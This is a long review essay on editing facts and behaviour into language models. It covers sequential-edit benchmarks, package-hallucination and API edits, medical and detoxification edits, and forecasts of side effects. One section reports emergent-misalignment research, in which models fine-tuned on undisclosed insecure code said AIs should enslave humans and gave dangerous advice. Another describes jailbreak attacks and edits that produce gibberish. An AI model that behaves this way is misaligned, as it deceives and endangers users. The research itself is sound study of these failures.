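Ma and colleagues made 20,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in batches of 100. StableEdit scored 90.61% on reliability and 88.38% on generalisation, compared with 86.10% and 81.15% for AlphaEdit. The gap was larger on unrelated questions, where StableEdit scored 48.23%, AlphaEdit 26.26% and the unedited model 38.93%. As in WikiBigEdit, this score counts correct answers rather than unchanged ones.

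StableEdit's reliability on WikiBigEdit fell from 81.22% after about 17,000 edits to 72.44% after 500,000. So the model didn't collapse, but it seems to have forgotten some edits or learned them less well.

Ma and colleagues tested general abilities with five GLUE tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or a sentence is grammatical. Llama 3's scores stayed close to their original level through 30,000 StableEdit edits. These classification scores are weak evidence of how well the edited model does mathematics or writes long answers, and 30,000 edits is far fewer than 500,000.

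Ma and colleagues also prove a stability result, but it is weaker than their paper's title suggests because it bounds the expected size of each update, not of their sum. Even 5,000 perpendicular updates of equal size would add up to about 71 times the size of one. Consecutive updates were nearly perpendicular in their measurements, but a small overlap among all 5,000 could still make the sum larger.

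The proof also assumes that the true average gradient changes less and less as editing continues. Nobody can observe that average directly, so Ma and colleagues show that their running estimates of it stabilize. But the formula for the mean makes this likely even if the true average is still changing quickly. After 20,000 edits, a batch of 100 can move the running mean by only 0.5% of the gap between that mean and the batch's own average.

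In their ablation, removing normalisation from StableEdit on Mistral-7B lowered reliability from 78.90% to 39.13%, which they call a collapse. The unedited model scored 39.14%, and its other scores were also almost identical to those in the ablation, so the edits apparently had no effect. This could happen if the step size suited only normalised gradients. The experiment therefore doesn't show that normalisation prevents damage from edits that do take effect.

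### Choosing layers and directions

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, think editors do unnecessary harm by changing the same layers for every fact. Their system has one small network that chooses which layers to edit and another that produces the weight changes. The reward for a choice of layers is

(reward from editing the chosen layers) − (reward from editing all the candidate layers)

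The network that chooses which layers to edit gains reward only if leaving some layers unchanged works better than editing them all. The underlying reward is higher when the model gives the new answer, its weights change little and its output on unrelated questions stays the same. The reward also takes recent edits into account, so that the network learns not to overwrite them.

HiEdit changed half of the candidate layers for each edit and improved on RLEdit by 8.48% on average. Its experiments include a run of 20,000 ZsRE edits on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Wang and colleagues say that models edited with existing methods began to lose general knowledge and earlier edits after about 5,000 edits in this run. Ma and colleagues found that RLEdit's GLUE scores stayed largely stable through 30,000 edits. Different tests could explain the disagreement, since a model can still classify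 sentences after it has forgotten many facts.

Liu and colleagues choose directions within a layer instead. Their editor, GEDIT, treats the most common key directions in Wikipedia text as core knowledge and blocks any change along them. In the other directions, it adjusts the strength of the protection, μ, for each edit. As in the simpler MEMIT formula, an edit gets s / (1 + s) of its intended change, where s = kᵀC⁻¹k / μ, k is the edited key and C summarises the keys from ordinary text. With μ at 1, an edit gets 80% of its intended change if kᵀC⁻¹k is 4, but only 20% if it is 0.25. Reducing μ to 0.0625 for the second edit raises it to 80%.

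GEDIT relaxes its protection for difficult edits, which helps them succeed. But these edits are difficult because their keys resemble those of many existing facts, so they are also the most likely to disturb other facts. GEDIT still doesn't change core directions, which limits the harm, but facts outside the core have no such guarantee.

GEDIT's experiments are well designed for studying accumulation. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits to models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, in batches of 1, 20 or 200, so each run had 10,000, 500 or 50 separate updates. They also gave the older editors protection for past edits to make the comparison fair. They report that every older method collapsed or degraded severely in at least one setting, while GEDIT worked in all of them. They count an edit as successful only if the new answer is the most probable one, which doesn't necessarily show what the model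 would write by itself.

These tests mostly use short questions and answers. *EvoEdit* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 16,835 edits written in ordinary prose, each containing several connected facts. The questions have four levels: filling in a missing phrase, answering a paraphrase, answering under a condition such as a date, and reasoning from several details. For example, a model might have to identify someone's next employer and then work out how long they stayed there.

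Cao and colleagues' editor adds noise to the model's internal vectors during training, so that the model trains on many slight variations of the same text. To limit forgetting, the editor then estimates which weights matter most to the new knowledge and merges only the changes to those weights into the model. They report better learning and less forgetting than with existing methods. A language model wrote the benchmark's texts and changed their facts to false ones, so the benchmark tests whether a model can absorb a passage but not how well it handles the consequences of real events.

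### A higher ceiling or kinder tests?

Jung and colleagues tested the same edited models in two ways, and their results show how much the scoring method matters. Their editor, GLIME, trains on each new fact together with three earlier edits and some general examples of better and worse answers. It also removes the part of each update that overlaps with directions used before. The table lists its results with those of the other editors, all on Llama 3 or 3.1 models with 8 billion weights. Only rows with the same letter are comparable.

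| Edits | Dataset | Editor | Scoring | Reliability | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 743 | ZsRE | AlphaEdit | Teacher forcing | 88.2% | A |
| 743 | ZsRE | GLIME | Teacher forcing | 91.5% | A |
| 743 | ZsRE | AlphaEdit | Model writes its own answer | 53.8% | B |
| 743 | ZsRE | GLIME | Model writes its own answer | 67.0% | B |
| 3,000 | ZsRE | AlphaEdit | Own answer, judged by another model | 70.1% | C |
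| 3,000 | ZsRE | UltraEdit | Own answer, judged by another model | 20.0% | C |
| 3,000 | ZsRE | CrispEdit, in rounds | Own answer, judged by another model | 71.1% | C |
| 20,000 | ZsRE | AlphaEdit | Matching tokens | 86.1% | D |
| 20,000 | ZsRE | UltraEdit | Matching tokens | 90.1% | D |
| 20,000 | ZsRE | StableEdit | Matching tokens | 90.6% | D |
| 500,000 | WikiBigEdit | UltraEdit | Matching tokens | 69.0% | E |
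| 500,000 | WikiBigEdit | StableEdit | Matching tokens | 72.4% | E |

UltraEdit scored 90.1% after 20,000 edits in one paper and 20.0% after 3,000 in another, on the same base model and dataset. More edits can hardly explain the higher score. Different settings may have contributed, but much of the gap probably comes from how answers were scored, since the unedited model scored 36.8% by token matching and only 2.1% when another model judged its answers. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that token matching may miss whether an edit really worked.

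Even the judged test is more lenient than ordinary chat use. Ikram and colleagues stop the model at the first full stop or line break, or after 40 tokens, so the test misses most of any rambling that would follow. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, letting models decide where to stop had turned many of the remaining successes into failures.

Still, newer methods can handle many more edits. ROME was failing after a few dozen, whereas CrispEdit learned about 71% of 3,000 facts over 30 rounds and kept the model's mathematics and instruction-following close to their original level. UltraEdit also preserved these abilities in the same experiment, but it taught the model far fewer facts. Ikram and colleagues report that CrispEdit still worked well with 10,000 edits. The evidence for 20,000 edits and above is much weaker, because the published reliability scores come from more lenient tests. It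 is better evidence that a model can keep working after that many edits than that it has learned them.

A method that learns edits better can also have worse locality. When the models wrote their own answers after the ZsRE edits, GLIME did better than AlphaEdit on the edited questions but worse on unrelated ones, scoring 13.3% compared with AlphaEdit's 18.7%.

These results don't show what would happen in a current frontier model. The largest model in the experiments on CrispEdit, StableEdit, GEDIT and GLIME has 8 billion weights. Wider layers might help, because keys have more room to point in unrelated directions. But many large models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the MLPs, so an edit to one expert might not apply when a reworded question is routed to different experts. Outside researchers can't edit the weights of closed commercial models, so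 only the developers could test this directly on them.

People also use frontier models for long tasks, where small increases in the failure rate add up. Suppose accumulated edits gave a model an extra 0.5% chance of failing at each step. The difference would barely show up on a short benchmark, but over a 100-step task, about 39% of attempts would have at least one extra failure.

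## How edits confined to one task have fared

Accumulated damage matters less to a developer who needs only a few corrections for a single task. Researchers have tried such edits on tasks involving software, medical questions, toxic output and scoring business proposals. The results vary widely, and even the best edits leave many errors.

### Invented package names

Programmers usually install packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. Most Python packages come from a public registry called PyPI. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under one of these invented names and wait for someone to install it.

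Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, tried to stop DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 from hallucinating packages by editing versions with about 7 or 8 billion weights. The task suits editing because software can check every answer. They counted a package as real if PyPI listed it and it had at least one release before the model's training data ended.

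To find requests that reliably led to invented names, they had each model answer every request five times and kept those where at least three answers contained one. This left 609 to 1,134 requests per model. They then edited each model four separate times, using 50 requests each time, and tested it on requests that none of the edits had used.

When someone asked Llama for packages that work with the ECMWF weather tools, it listed two real packages (`cffi` and `iris`) and two invented ones (`ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`). Rather than correct a single fact, the edit has to make invented package names in general less likely without making the model stop recommending packages. The method, BOUND, has three steps.

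1. Find the weight matrices that matter most. For each request, BOUND computes a risk score, R = LSE(z_invented) − λ·LSE(z_real). The z terms are the model's raw scores for the first tokens of the invented and real names. LSE combines several scores into one number close to the highest of them, and λ sets how much the real names count. BOUND then picks the five matrices with the strongest influence on R.
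2. Attach a small LoRA adapter to each of those matrices.
3. Train the adapters to minimise L = L_real + 0.15·L_invented + 0.03·L_same.

L_real is low when the model writes the real names. L_invented averages −log(1 − p) over the invented names, where p is the probability the model assigns to a name. This value is 0.69 for a name with a 50% probability and 0.01 for one with a 1% probability. L_same penalises changes to the model's predictions on the original request and on prompts about real packages.

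The table gives results on the unused requests, averaged over the three models. DINM is an editor designed to reduce toxic output.

| Method | Answers with an invented name | Invented share of all names | Answers with a real name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 85.7% | 44.2% | 80.5% |
| BOUND | 31.1% | 15.3% | 82.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 45.8% | 27.5% | 78.9% |
| DINM | 35.8% | 23.6% | 47.0% |
| ROME | 31.8% | 31.5% | 22.0% |
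| MEMIT | 77.4% | 41.4% | 80.6% |

ROME matches BOUND in the first column only because the models it edited mostly stopped naming packages. After ROME, just 1.5% of Llama's answers contained a real package name. BOUND kept the models useful, although Qwen3's share of answers with a real package name fell from 79.9% to 74.3%.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the edits carried over to related tasks. The share of package names that were invented fell from 33.4% to 22.0% when the models wrote installation commands, but only from 26.2% to 22.8% when they wrote whole programs. Full fine-tuning did much worse here than the table suggests. In the installation test, the fine-tuned Llama and Qwen3 models almost never named a real package, although both had done so in most of their recommendations, so testing only recommendations would have missed this damage.

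BOUND did little harm to general coding. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the first-attempt pass rate changed by at most about 1.4 percentage points. But the requests used to test package recommendations had all already caused trouble, so they don't show whether the edits made ordinary recommendations worse. A package also counted as "real" if it existed, even if it was useless for the job.

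All three parts of the training objective mattered. Without L_real, only 15% of answers contained a real package. Without L_invented or L_same, more than 56% of the names were invented, which is worse than not editing. The edit's success therefore depended on examples of both good and bad answers, which the registry could label automatically.

The same registry makes the edit less necessary. A program could look up every name on PyPI and delete any that aren't there, which would remove all the invented names instead of about two thirds. Liu and colleagues didn't test such a filter. Their closest comparison was a procedure in which the model drafts a list, checks it and tries again up to five times. On the requests used for editing, the procedure reduced the share of answers with an invented name by 29.6%, compared with 75.9% for BOUND, and took about twice as long per answer.

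A filter would approve a malicious package once an attacker had registered the name, but an edit that makes the model less likely to suggest that name would still help. The edit is also practical to use alongside a filter, since it takes under two minutes, its adapters occupy about 731 kilobytes, and a developer can remove them to restore the original model.

### Outdated programming interfaces

Real packages also change their application programming interfaces (APIs), the sets of functions they offer to other programs. Maintainers often mark a function as deprecated, meaning that it will eventually be removed. For example, PyTorch, a machine-learning library, is replacing `torch.svd()` with `torch.linalg.svd()`. This is close to the renamed-function edit described earlier, except that the library is public.

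Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, tested ten editing methods on such changes in three small code models with 1.3 to 3 billion weights. They collected code from public repositories and kept the cases where a model completed a line with the deprecated function. That gave 905 to 1,401 edits per model, covering over 70 functions in eight Python libraries.

The most successful existing method was AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA that gives more capacity to the more important matrices, but it also changed many unrelated completions. Lin and colleagues suspected that it was overwriting general knowledge, so they measured how strongly each layer affected the model's prediction of each new function name. Their version, AdaLoRA-L, freezes the layers that matter for every function and trains only layers that matter mainly for the one being edited.

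The comparison method, REPLACEAPI, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It looks for deprecated names in the model's output, replaces them with the new names from a list, and has the model continue from there. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder used the right function. The last column uses test code chosen to look similar to the edited code, and there the right function is the one the model used before the edit.

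| Method | Edited code | Same code, rewritten | Different code, same function | Code that shouldn't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.7% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 99.3% |
| ROME | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.4% | 43.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 7.1% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 85.2% |
| GRACE | 97.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 99.2% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| REPLACEAPI | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

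ROME and AlphaEdit barely worked. Both need a subject whose key they can edit, and a half-written function has no obvious subject comparable to "the United Kingdom". AdaLoRA-L did far better and kept HumanEval scores within a point of the original, whereas plain AdaLoRA lowered them by 4 to 10 points.

Still, REPLACEAPI was clearly better on different code and did almost no damage. Lin and colleagues argue that AdaLoRA-L has a deeper advantage because it teaches the model to call the new function with the right arguments. On the edited code, AdaLoRA-L reproduced the whole correct line 63.9% of the time, compared with 22.8% for REPLACEAPI, but the edit had trained it to write that line. On different code, AdaLoRA-L scored 21.4% and REPLACEAPI 22.8%, and AdaLoRA-L was also behind on the other two models. The evidence for the deeper advantage is therefore weak.

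Speed is a more convincing advantage of editing. REPLACEAPI took about twice as long per completion, and a programmer has to wait for it to check the text before seeing anything. Someone also has to maintain its list of replacements, although editing requires the same information.

### Does the edited code actually run?

A working program needs more than the right function name. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) tested edited models by running the code the models wrote. They invented changes to 140 Python functions, such as renaming `tuple` to `create_tuple` or adding a required argument, and built an environment in which only the changed versions worked. They then edited three code models with about 7 billion weights and gave them programming problems the models could solve before the edits.

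After a single edit with GRACE, the best or nearly the best method, the models solved 64% to 69% of new problems that called for the changed function, given five attempts at each. They solved 83% to 93% of problems that didn't involve that function. MEMIT did much more damage, leaving models able to solve only 28% to 81% of the unrelated problems.

Many of the successes had little to do with the edit, because a program can often avoid a function altogether. Chhetri and colleagues looked at problems where the model had used the original function before the edit. On CodeLlama, GRACE led to working programs for 41% of these problems, but the model used the changed function correctly in only 13%. In the other 28%, it found a way around it. When they tested problems that can't be solved without the function, no method got above 20%. (Every score in that test is a multiple of 10%, so it probably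 used only about ten problems.)

A workaround can be acceptable. If a company renames a function and its coding assistant writes a correct program without using that function, the programmer may be happy. But the success can't be credited to the edit, and the next program may call the old name and crash.

Successive edits did much more harm. Every model edited with ROME, MEMIT or either of two other methods ended up solving none of the problems. One endlessly repeated `def`, the Python word that starts a function. Models edited with GRACE still solved 52% to 58% of problems with changed functions and 81% to 95% of the unrelated ones.

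These results look much worse than those for AdaLoRA-L, and the two teams disagree about whose test is more informative. Lin and colleagues object that invented changes are unrealistic. Chhetri and colleagues reply that a model may already have seen real changes in training, so an edit might only bring out something it knew. That seems quite likely for two of the models Lin and colleagues used, because every function in their benchmark was deprecated before those models' training data ended. A few functions were deprecated after the third model's training data ended, and edits to those carried over slightly less well to different code. Nobody seems to have run programs written by models edited with AdaLoRA-L in a test like Chhetri and colleagues', which would help settle the question.

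### Medical facts

Medicine has well-defined facts and people who can check them, but a mistake could hurt someone. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) edited three models with 3 to 8 billion weights to correct their wrong answers to questions from professional medical exams. They also wrote new clinical scenarios that required the same knowledge, and chose unrelated questions that each model had answered correctly. By design, the unedited models scored 0% on the exam questions and the scenarios, and 100% on the unrelated questions.

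These are the results for single edits to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, using questions from Indian medical entrance exams:

| Method | Edited questions | New scenarios | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 46.6% | 41.6% | 70.8% |
| ROME | 32.7% | 29.6% | 61.6% |
| MEMIT | 28.3% | 25.2% | 64.8% |
| GRACE | 36.0% | 29.2% | 80.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9% | 31.2% | 86.7% |

Each question has four options, so a model that dropped its old wrong answer and guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time. ROME and MEMIT did no better than that on the questions they had edited. LoRA, the fine-tuning method, corrected the most answers but lost almost 30% of the unrelated ones.

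Chen and colleagues think an answer alone gives the model too little to learn from. They have the model read a reference text and write an explanation of why the answer is correct, then edit that explanation into the model. This raised scores by an average of 6% to 11%, depending on the model. The improvement is useful and fits the earlier finding that models learn facts more deeply from varied text, but the edits are still far from reliable enough for clinical use.

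They also made up to 100 edits in sequence. LoRA's accuracy dropped to nearly zero after 50 to 100 edits. After 50 edits with MEMIT, both Llama models scored 0% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. AlphaEdit was much more stable. With it, the 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 77.9% on GSM8K before the edits and 76.5% after all 100.

AlphaEdit's damage was mostly in medicine. On the medical subjects in MMLU, accuracy fell by 28.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and by more than 9% for both Llama models. The Llama models lost only about 3% on other subjects, and Qwen's mathematics score rose slightly. A hospital that ran only general tests could therefore conclude that the edits were harmless when the model had become considerably worse at medicine. For task-specific editing, the worst damage is in the domain the developer cares about, though the developer is also most likely to test that domain.

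These results are hard to apply for two reasons. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out retrieval, the obvious alternative for a hospital. Real medical updates also often change several facts together, as when a guideline is revised or a new drug interaction is discovered. *MedREK* (2025), which proposes a retrieval-based editor for medicine, notes that researchers have hardly studied batches of medical edits.

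### Toxic output

Some developers want to edit a model's behaviour rather than its facts, so that it refuses harmful requests. A typical attack combines a harmful question, such as how to hack a cash machine, with instructions meant to make the model answer. The editing method DINM compares the model's internal vectors for safe and unsafe answers to find where they differ, then changes the weights there to train the model to refuse. Researchers usually judge the result with a classifier that labels each answer safe or unsafe.

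In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) read edited models' answers and found that many of the "safe" ones were gibberish, a problem they call pseudo-detoxification. For example, a model might respond to a question about a cash machine by repeating "Car. Car. Car.", which a safety classifier accepts because it contains nothing harmful.

In tests on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, DINM with strong settings removed nearly all the unsafe answers to 50 attacks, but three of the models then produced almost nothing except repetition. Only Qwen2-7B stayed both safe and coherent. Weaker settings caused less repetition but left more unsafe answers.

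Dong and colleagues then counted repetition as a failure and edited each model against ten attacks, one after another. The number of failures fell steadily only for Llama 2. Three models became increasingly repetitive, and on a fourth the edits interfered with each other and made unsafe answers more common. Even Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits. People might try far more than ten attacks on a public chatbot.

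Dong and colleagues also translated 100 test cases into eight languages and found that edits made in English mostly failed to protect the models in the others. Qwen2-7B with DINM was again the main exception. FT-M, the fine-tuning method they tested for comparison, generally did worse than DINM and sometimes made models less safe.

An edit against toxicity can also err in the other direction, changing more of the model's behaviour than it should. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) describes this over-editing as a common fault of existing methods. It proposes an editor, ToxEdit, meant to avoid the problem, and reports better results on both safety and general abilities. Given Dong and colleagues' findings, any such claim would be worth checking by reading a sample of the answers.

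Reducing toxicity is arguably an unbounded task. The desired response is simple, but nobody can list all the harmful questions, the ways of disguising them or the languages they might be asked in.

### One expert's judgement

Even the correct output is unclear when an edit targets an expert's opinions. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model score business proposals as a particular expert would. Nine experts had scored proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

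The effect of editing varied widely between experts, although the paper describes the changes as small but reliable. Accuracy didn't change for one expert and rose by 24 percentage points for another. Averaged over the nine experts, accuracy was 16% for the unedited model, 27% with a few examples in the prompt, 29% with AlphaEdit and 33% with LoRA. AlphaEdit slightly outperformed LoRA for five experts, but LoRA was ahead by almost 26 points for one of the others.

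In Lin and colleagues' results, AlphaEdit produced no gain for the expert whose scores the model had matched most often before editing, and a 21-point gain for the expert it had matched least often. These results run counter to their suggestion that editing works best when the expert already scores much as the model does, although low initial agreement may have left more room for improvement.

More surprisingly, adding the experts' stated decision criteria to the edit lowered accuracy for seven of the nine, compared with using only their professional background. The experts wrote these criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalising. Experts also disagree with each other and change their minds.

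The share of scores that were wrong by two points or more fell from 54.3% to 41.6%, so I wouldn't call this a complete failure. But the edited model's scores still differed from the expert's most of the time, and a developer would have no independent way to tell which scores were right.

### When narrow training has broad effects

All of these studies rely on a narrow change having mostly narrow effects. The best-known evidence against this comes from fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a request for code with an insecure program and didn't mention the flaw. The training text contained nothing about ethics or AI. Yet when they asked the model a selection of unrelated open questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no such answers. For example, the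 fine-tuned model said that AIs should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice.

The insecure code alone didn't cause this. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the fine-tuned model behaved normally on other tasks. Without that stated reason, the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code.

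Later work supports this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the model's internal vectors that corresponds to a "toxic persona" and strongly affects the behaviour. They also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the behaviour. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, in models with as few as half a billion weights.

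It isn't clear how much of this applies to knowledge edits, but there are two good reasons to expect less trouble. First, edits use far fewer examples, and Betley and colleagues found much less misalignment when they trained on 500 different examples instead of 6,000. Second, most edits teach the model something true and harmless. Learning that Boris Johnson is prime minister, or that a function has a new name, doesn't suggest that the assistant is malicious.

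However, even a small weight change can produce the effect. Turner and colleagues did so with a single rank-one adapter, which has the same mathematical form as a ROME edit. The edits that worked best on software were also small LoRA adapters, so there is little distinction between editing and fine-tuning. An edit that deliberately inserts harmful content, or a large batch of medical edits based on a bad source, could plausibly have similar effects. None of the domain studies described here tested edited models with open questions of this kind, and a coding test such as HumanEval wouldn't detect the problem.

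### Which tasks suited editing

The package-name edits and AdaLoRA-L are the clearest successes. In both cases, software could separate good outputs from bad ones, and the researchers used these checks both to build the edit and to test it. The models were also probably capable of the right behaviour already. Most of their answers named real packages before the edit, and many of the models had probably been trained on text that included the new functions. Editing a model to favour one behaviour it already has over another may be easier than teaching it a new one.

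Knowing the correct answer in advance wasn't enough to make an edit work. The medical questions had answer keys, but applying the answer to a new patient takes reasoning that an edit doesn't supply. The toxicity edits had a simple target, a refusal, but the range of possible inputs was unlimited. The method also mattered. On software, trained adapters with a penalty or restriction to protect other behaviour did much better than ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, which are designed for facts with a clear subject.

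The lookup-table objection to bounded editing applies to both successes, because a simple program outside the model could do much of the job. Editing is then worthwhile only if it is faster, works offline, or improves answers that the program can't repair.

This may be one reason there is so little sign of editing in practice. Lin and colleagues recommend AdaLoRA-L for some production settings but don't report using it in one, and no other team reports production use either. As of October 2026, no developer seems to have publicly reported shipping a direct knowledge edit in a production model. Some may have shipped one without saying so, since companies rarely explain how they fix individual errors.

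There are also too few studies to say how much the task matters. Only one study covers package names. The two on programming interfaces tested seven of the same editors, but in very different ways. One checked single lines of code after real changes, and the other ran whole programs after invented changes. The largest model edited directly in any of these studies has 8 billion weights. AlphaEdit is the only editor that appears in the work on interfaces, medicine and expert judgement, where it scored 1% to 7%, 33% to 60% and 20% to 39% on the main tests. These scores don't show which domain is easiest to edit, because the interface test looks for a function name in free text, the medical test is multiple choice, and the expert judgement test requires an exact match with one person's opinion.

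## Can side effects be forecast or bounded before release?

In the domain studies, researchers found out what an edit had damaged by making it and testing the result. Before release, developers would also like a forecast of which answers an edit is likely to disturb, so that they could test those first or drop the edit. They would also like a bound on how many answers could have changed, including answers to questions nobody thought to test.

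### Which edits do the most damage

In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on two artificial networks of facts, so they knew everything each model had learned. Each network had 200 entities and 50 relations. Every link was equally likely in one network, while in the other a few entities had many links and most had few, which is closer to real knowledge. They trained three models of different depths on each network, then edited them with ROME.

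The edits mostly damaged other facts about the edited subject, as expected from ROME's subject-based key. Only 17% to 57% of those facts remained intact after an edit, depending on the model, compared with at least 99% of facts that shared only the relation.

The number of facts about a subject predicted the damage well in the uneven network, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.94, but the correlations were only 0.26 to 0.33 in the even network. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because damage is measured as a drop in accuracy, apparently over all the model's facts. If every edit destroyed half of what a model knew about its subject, a subject with 40 facts would lose 20 and a subject with four would lose two. An edit to the UK therefore needs a longer test list than an edit to a village, but the correlation doesn't show that any single fact about the UK is more fragile.

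Takahashi and colleagues also compared the facts that changed with other facts about the same subject that didn't.

| Property of the other fact | What it measures | Gap between changed and unchanged facts, over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Relation similarity | How close its relation's vector is to the edited relation's | 0.03 to 0.11 higher |
| Object density | How crowded the space around its answer's vector is | From 0.02 lower to 0.07 higher |
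| Distortion | How far the final vector moves for each unit the subject's vector moves | 15% to 28% higher |

The density gap reverses in one model and is below 0.01 in four others, although the paper describes all three gaps as consistent. Distortion is more reliable, but a developer can calculate it only after making the edit. The gaps are also differences between averages, which don't show how much the two groups overlap, so a developer couldn't use them to declare a particular fact safe.

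It isn't clear that such findings carry over to larger models. In *"Why" Has the Least Side Effect on Model Editing* (2024), Pan, Chen and colleagues used MEMIT to update models with answers to news questions, sorted by question word. When they edited LLaMA-2 7B one fact at a time, its accuracy on three sets of science questions fell to about 50% after five edits for every question type. Edits to "which" and "what" questions caused a second drop after about ten edits, while edits to "why" questions never did. GPT-2 XL, the smaller model, fell straight to its lowest level for every question type, so testing on it would not have shown a developer which types were safer to edit in LLaMA-2 7B.

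### Gradient similarity

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a forecast that works fact by fact. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine similarity between the gradients of two answers' probabilities:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

Here x is the edited fact, y is another fact, and each has a question q and an original answer a. There is a simple reason to expect this to work. If an edit moved the weights a small distance ε in the direction that lowers P(aₓ | qₓ) fastest, the other answer's probability would change by about

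−ε × ‖∇P(a_y | q_y)‖ × GradSim(x, y)

If "Theresa May" and her birthplace, "Eastbourne", have similar gradients, making "Theresa May" less likely should also make "Eastbourne" less likely. But real edits are larger than the formula assumes and follow other directions, and the formula doesn't predict which answer will replace "Eastbourne".

On RippleEdits questions, GradSim correlated with how well the new answers carried over to dependent facts. The highest correlation was 0.85, which would account for about 72% of the variation. The results fell into two clusters, successes and failures, so the correlation could be high even if GradSim predicts little within each cluster.

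Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation with GradSim for facts that should have stayed the same, which they take as confirmation that GradSim is specific to ripple effects. For a developer worried about side effects, this means that GradSim doesn't forecast whether an edit will change facts it should leave alone. It does help to explain some failures. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models asked for his language tended to answer "Syria". The gradient for that answer was much closer to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. When an edit in one language failed to reach another, GradSim was mostly near zero. Someone has to supply each question before its gradient can be calculated, so GradSim can rank a list of possible consequences but can't add to it.

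### Where a fact is stored

Causal tracing is another possible forecast. If it finds the layer that carries a fact, editing that layer should work best. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew, making each edit at several layers and comparing the edit's success with the tracing result for that fact and layer.

The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing had placed there (a correlation of −0.13). Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the final layer, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested. Tracing also added little for other editing methods, or when the score was the change to neighbouring subjects, so it doesn't forecast that kind of side effect either.

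Researchers suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. A developer should choose a layer by testing edits at different layers and comparing the results.

### A bound for gated edits

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, prove a bound for edits that a detector switches on. The detector fires when the hidden state for a prompt is close enough to a stored one, much as in GRACE. How often it fires by mistake depends on how spread out the model's hidden states are, which they measure as an intrinsic dimension:

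n = −1 − log₂ p

Here p is the probability that a simple linear test, at the chosen threshold, fails to separate two randomly drawn prompts. The chance that a random prompt sets off the detector is then at most

2^(−(1 + n)/2)

Substituting the first formula into the second reduces the bound to √p. With an intrinsic dimension of 20, at most about 1 prompt in 1,400 would set off the detector, and with a dimension of 40, at most about 1 in 1.5 million would.

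Showing that a model reaches the higher figure takes a lot of data. Sutton and colleagues estimated the dimension of several models from 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, which form about 400 million ordered pairs. If the test failed on one of those pairs, the bound would be 1 in 20,000. Supporting a rate of one in a million this way would take roughly a million prompts.

The measure correctly predicted the general pattern in the experiments. With detectors in the middle and later layers of Llama 3, GPT-J and Mamba, almost no other prompt from the test set triggered an edit. Early layers had a lower intrinsic dimension and were less selective.

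The theorem bounds only false alarms, in which the detector responds to a prompt it should ignore. Sutton and colleagues want each edit to change the answer to a single prompt, so a detector that ignored every paraphrase of the prime minister question would meet their goal. Putting an edit into an existing layer also replaces one of that layer's neurons. Losing the neuron changed some outputs by itself, and the bound doesn't include that damage.

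### What locality scores miss

Forecasting or bounding side effects requires a reliable way to measure them. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) argues that the usual locality scores are unreliable because they compare the edited model with a dataset's answers instead of with the model before the edit.

An unedited Llama 3 model's answers to 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE agreed in meaning with the dataset's only 33% of the time. Even when they agreed, the wording matched exactly in 0.5% of cases, since a model may write "MIT" where the dataset has the full name. On the questions where the model disagreed with the dataset, it still got 37.6% of the tokens right under teacher forcing. A model that knows none of the answers can therefore score in the high thirties.

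Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's predictions for the next token before and after the edit, at the point where the answer would begin. One measure is KL divergence, which is zero if no probability has changed. The other is the overlap between the k most likely tokens before and after:

overlap = (number of tokens on both lists) / k

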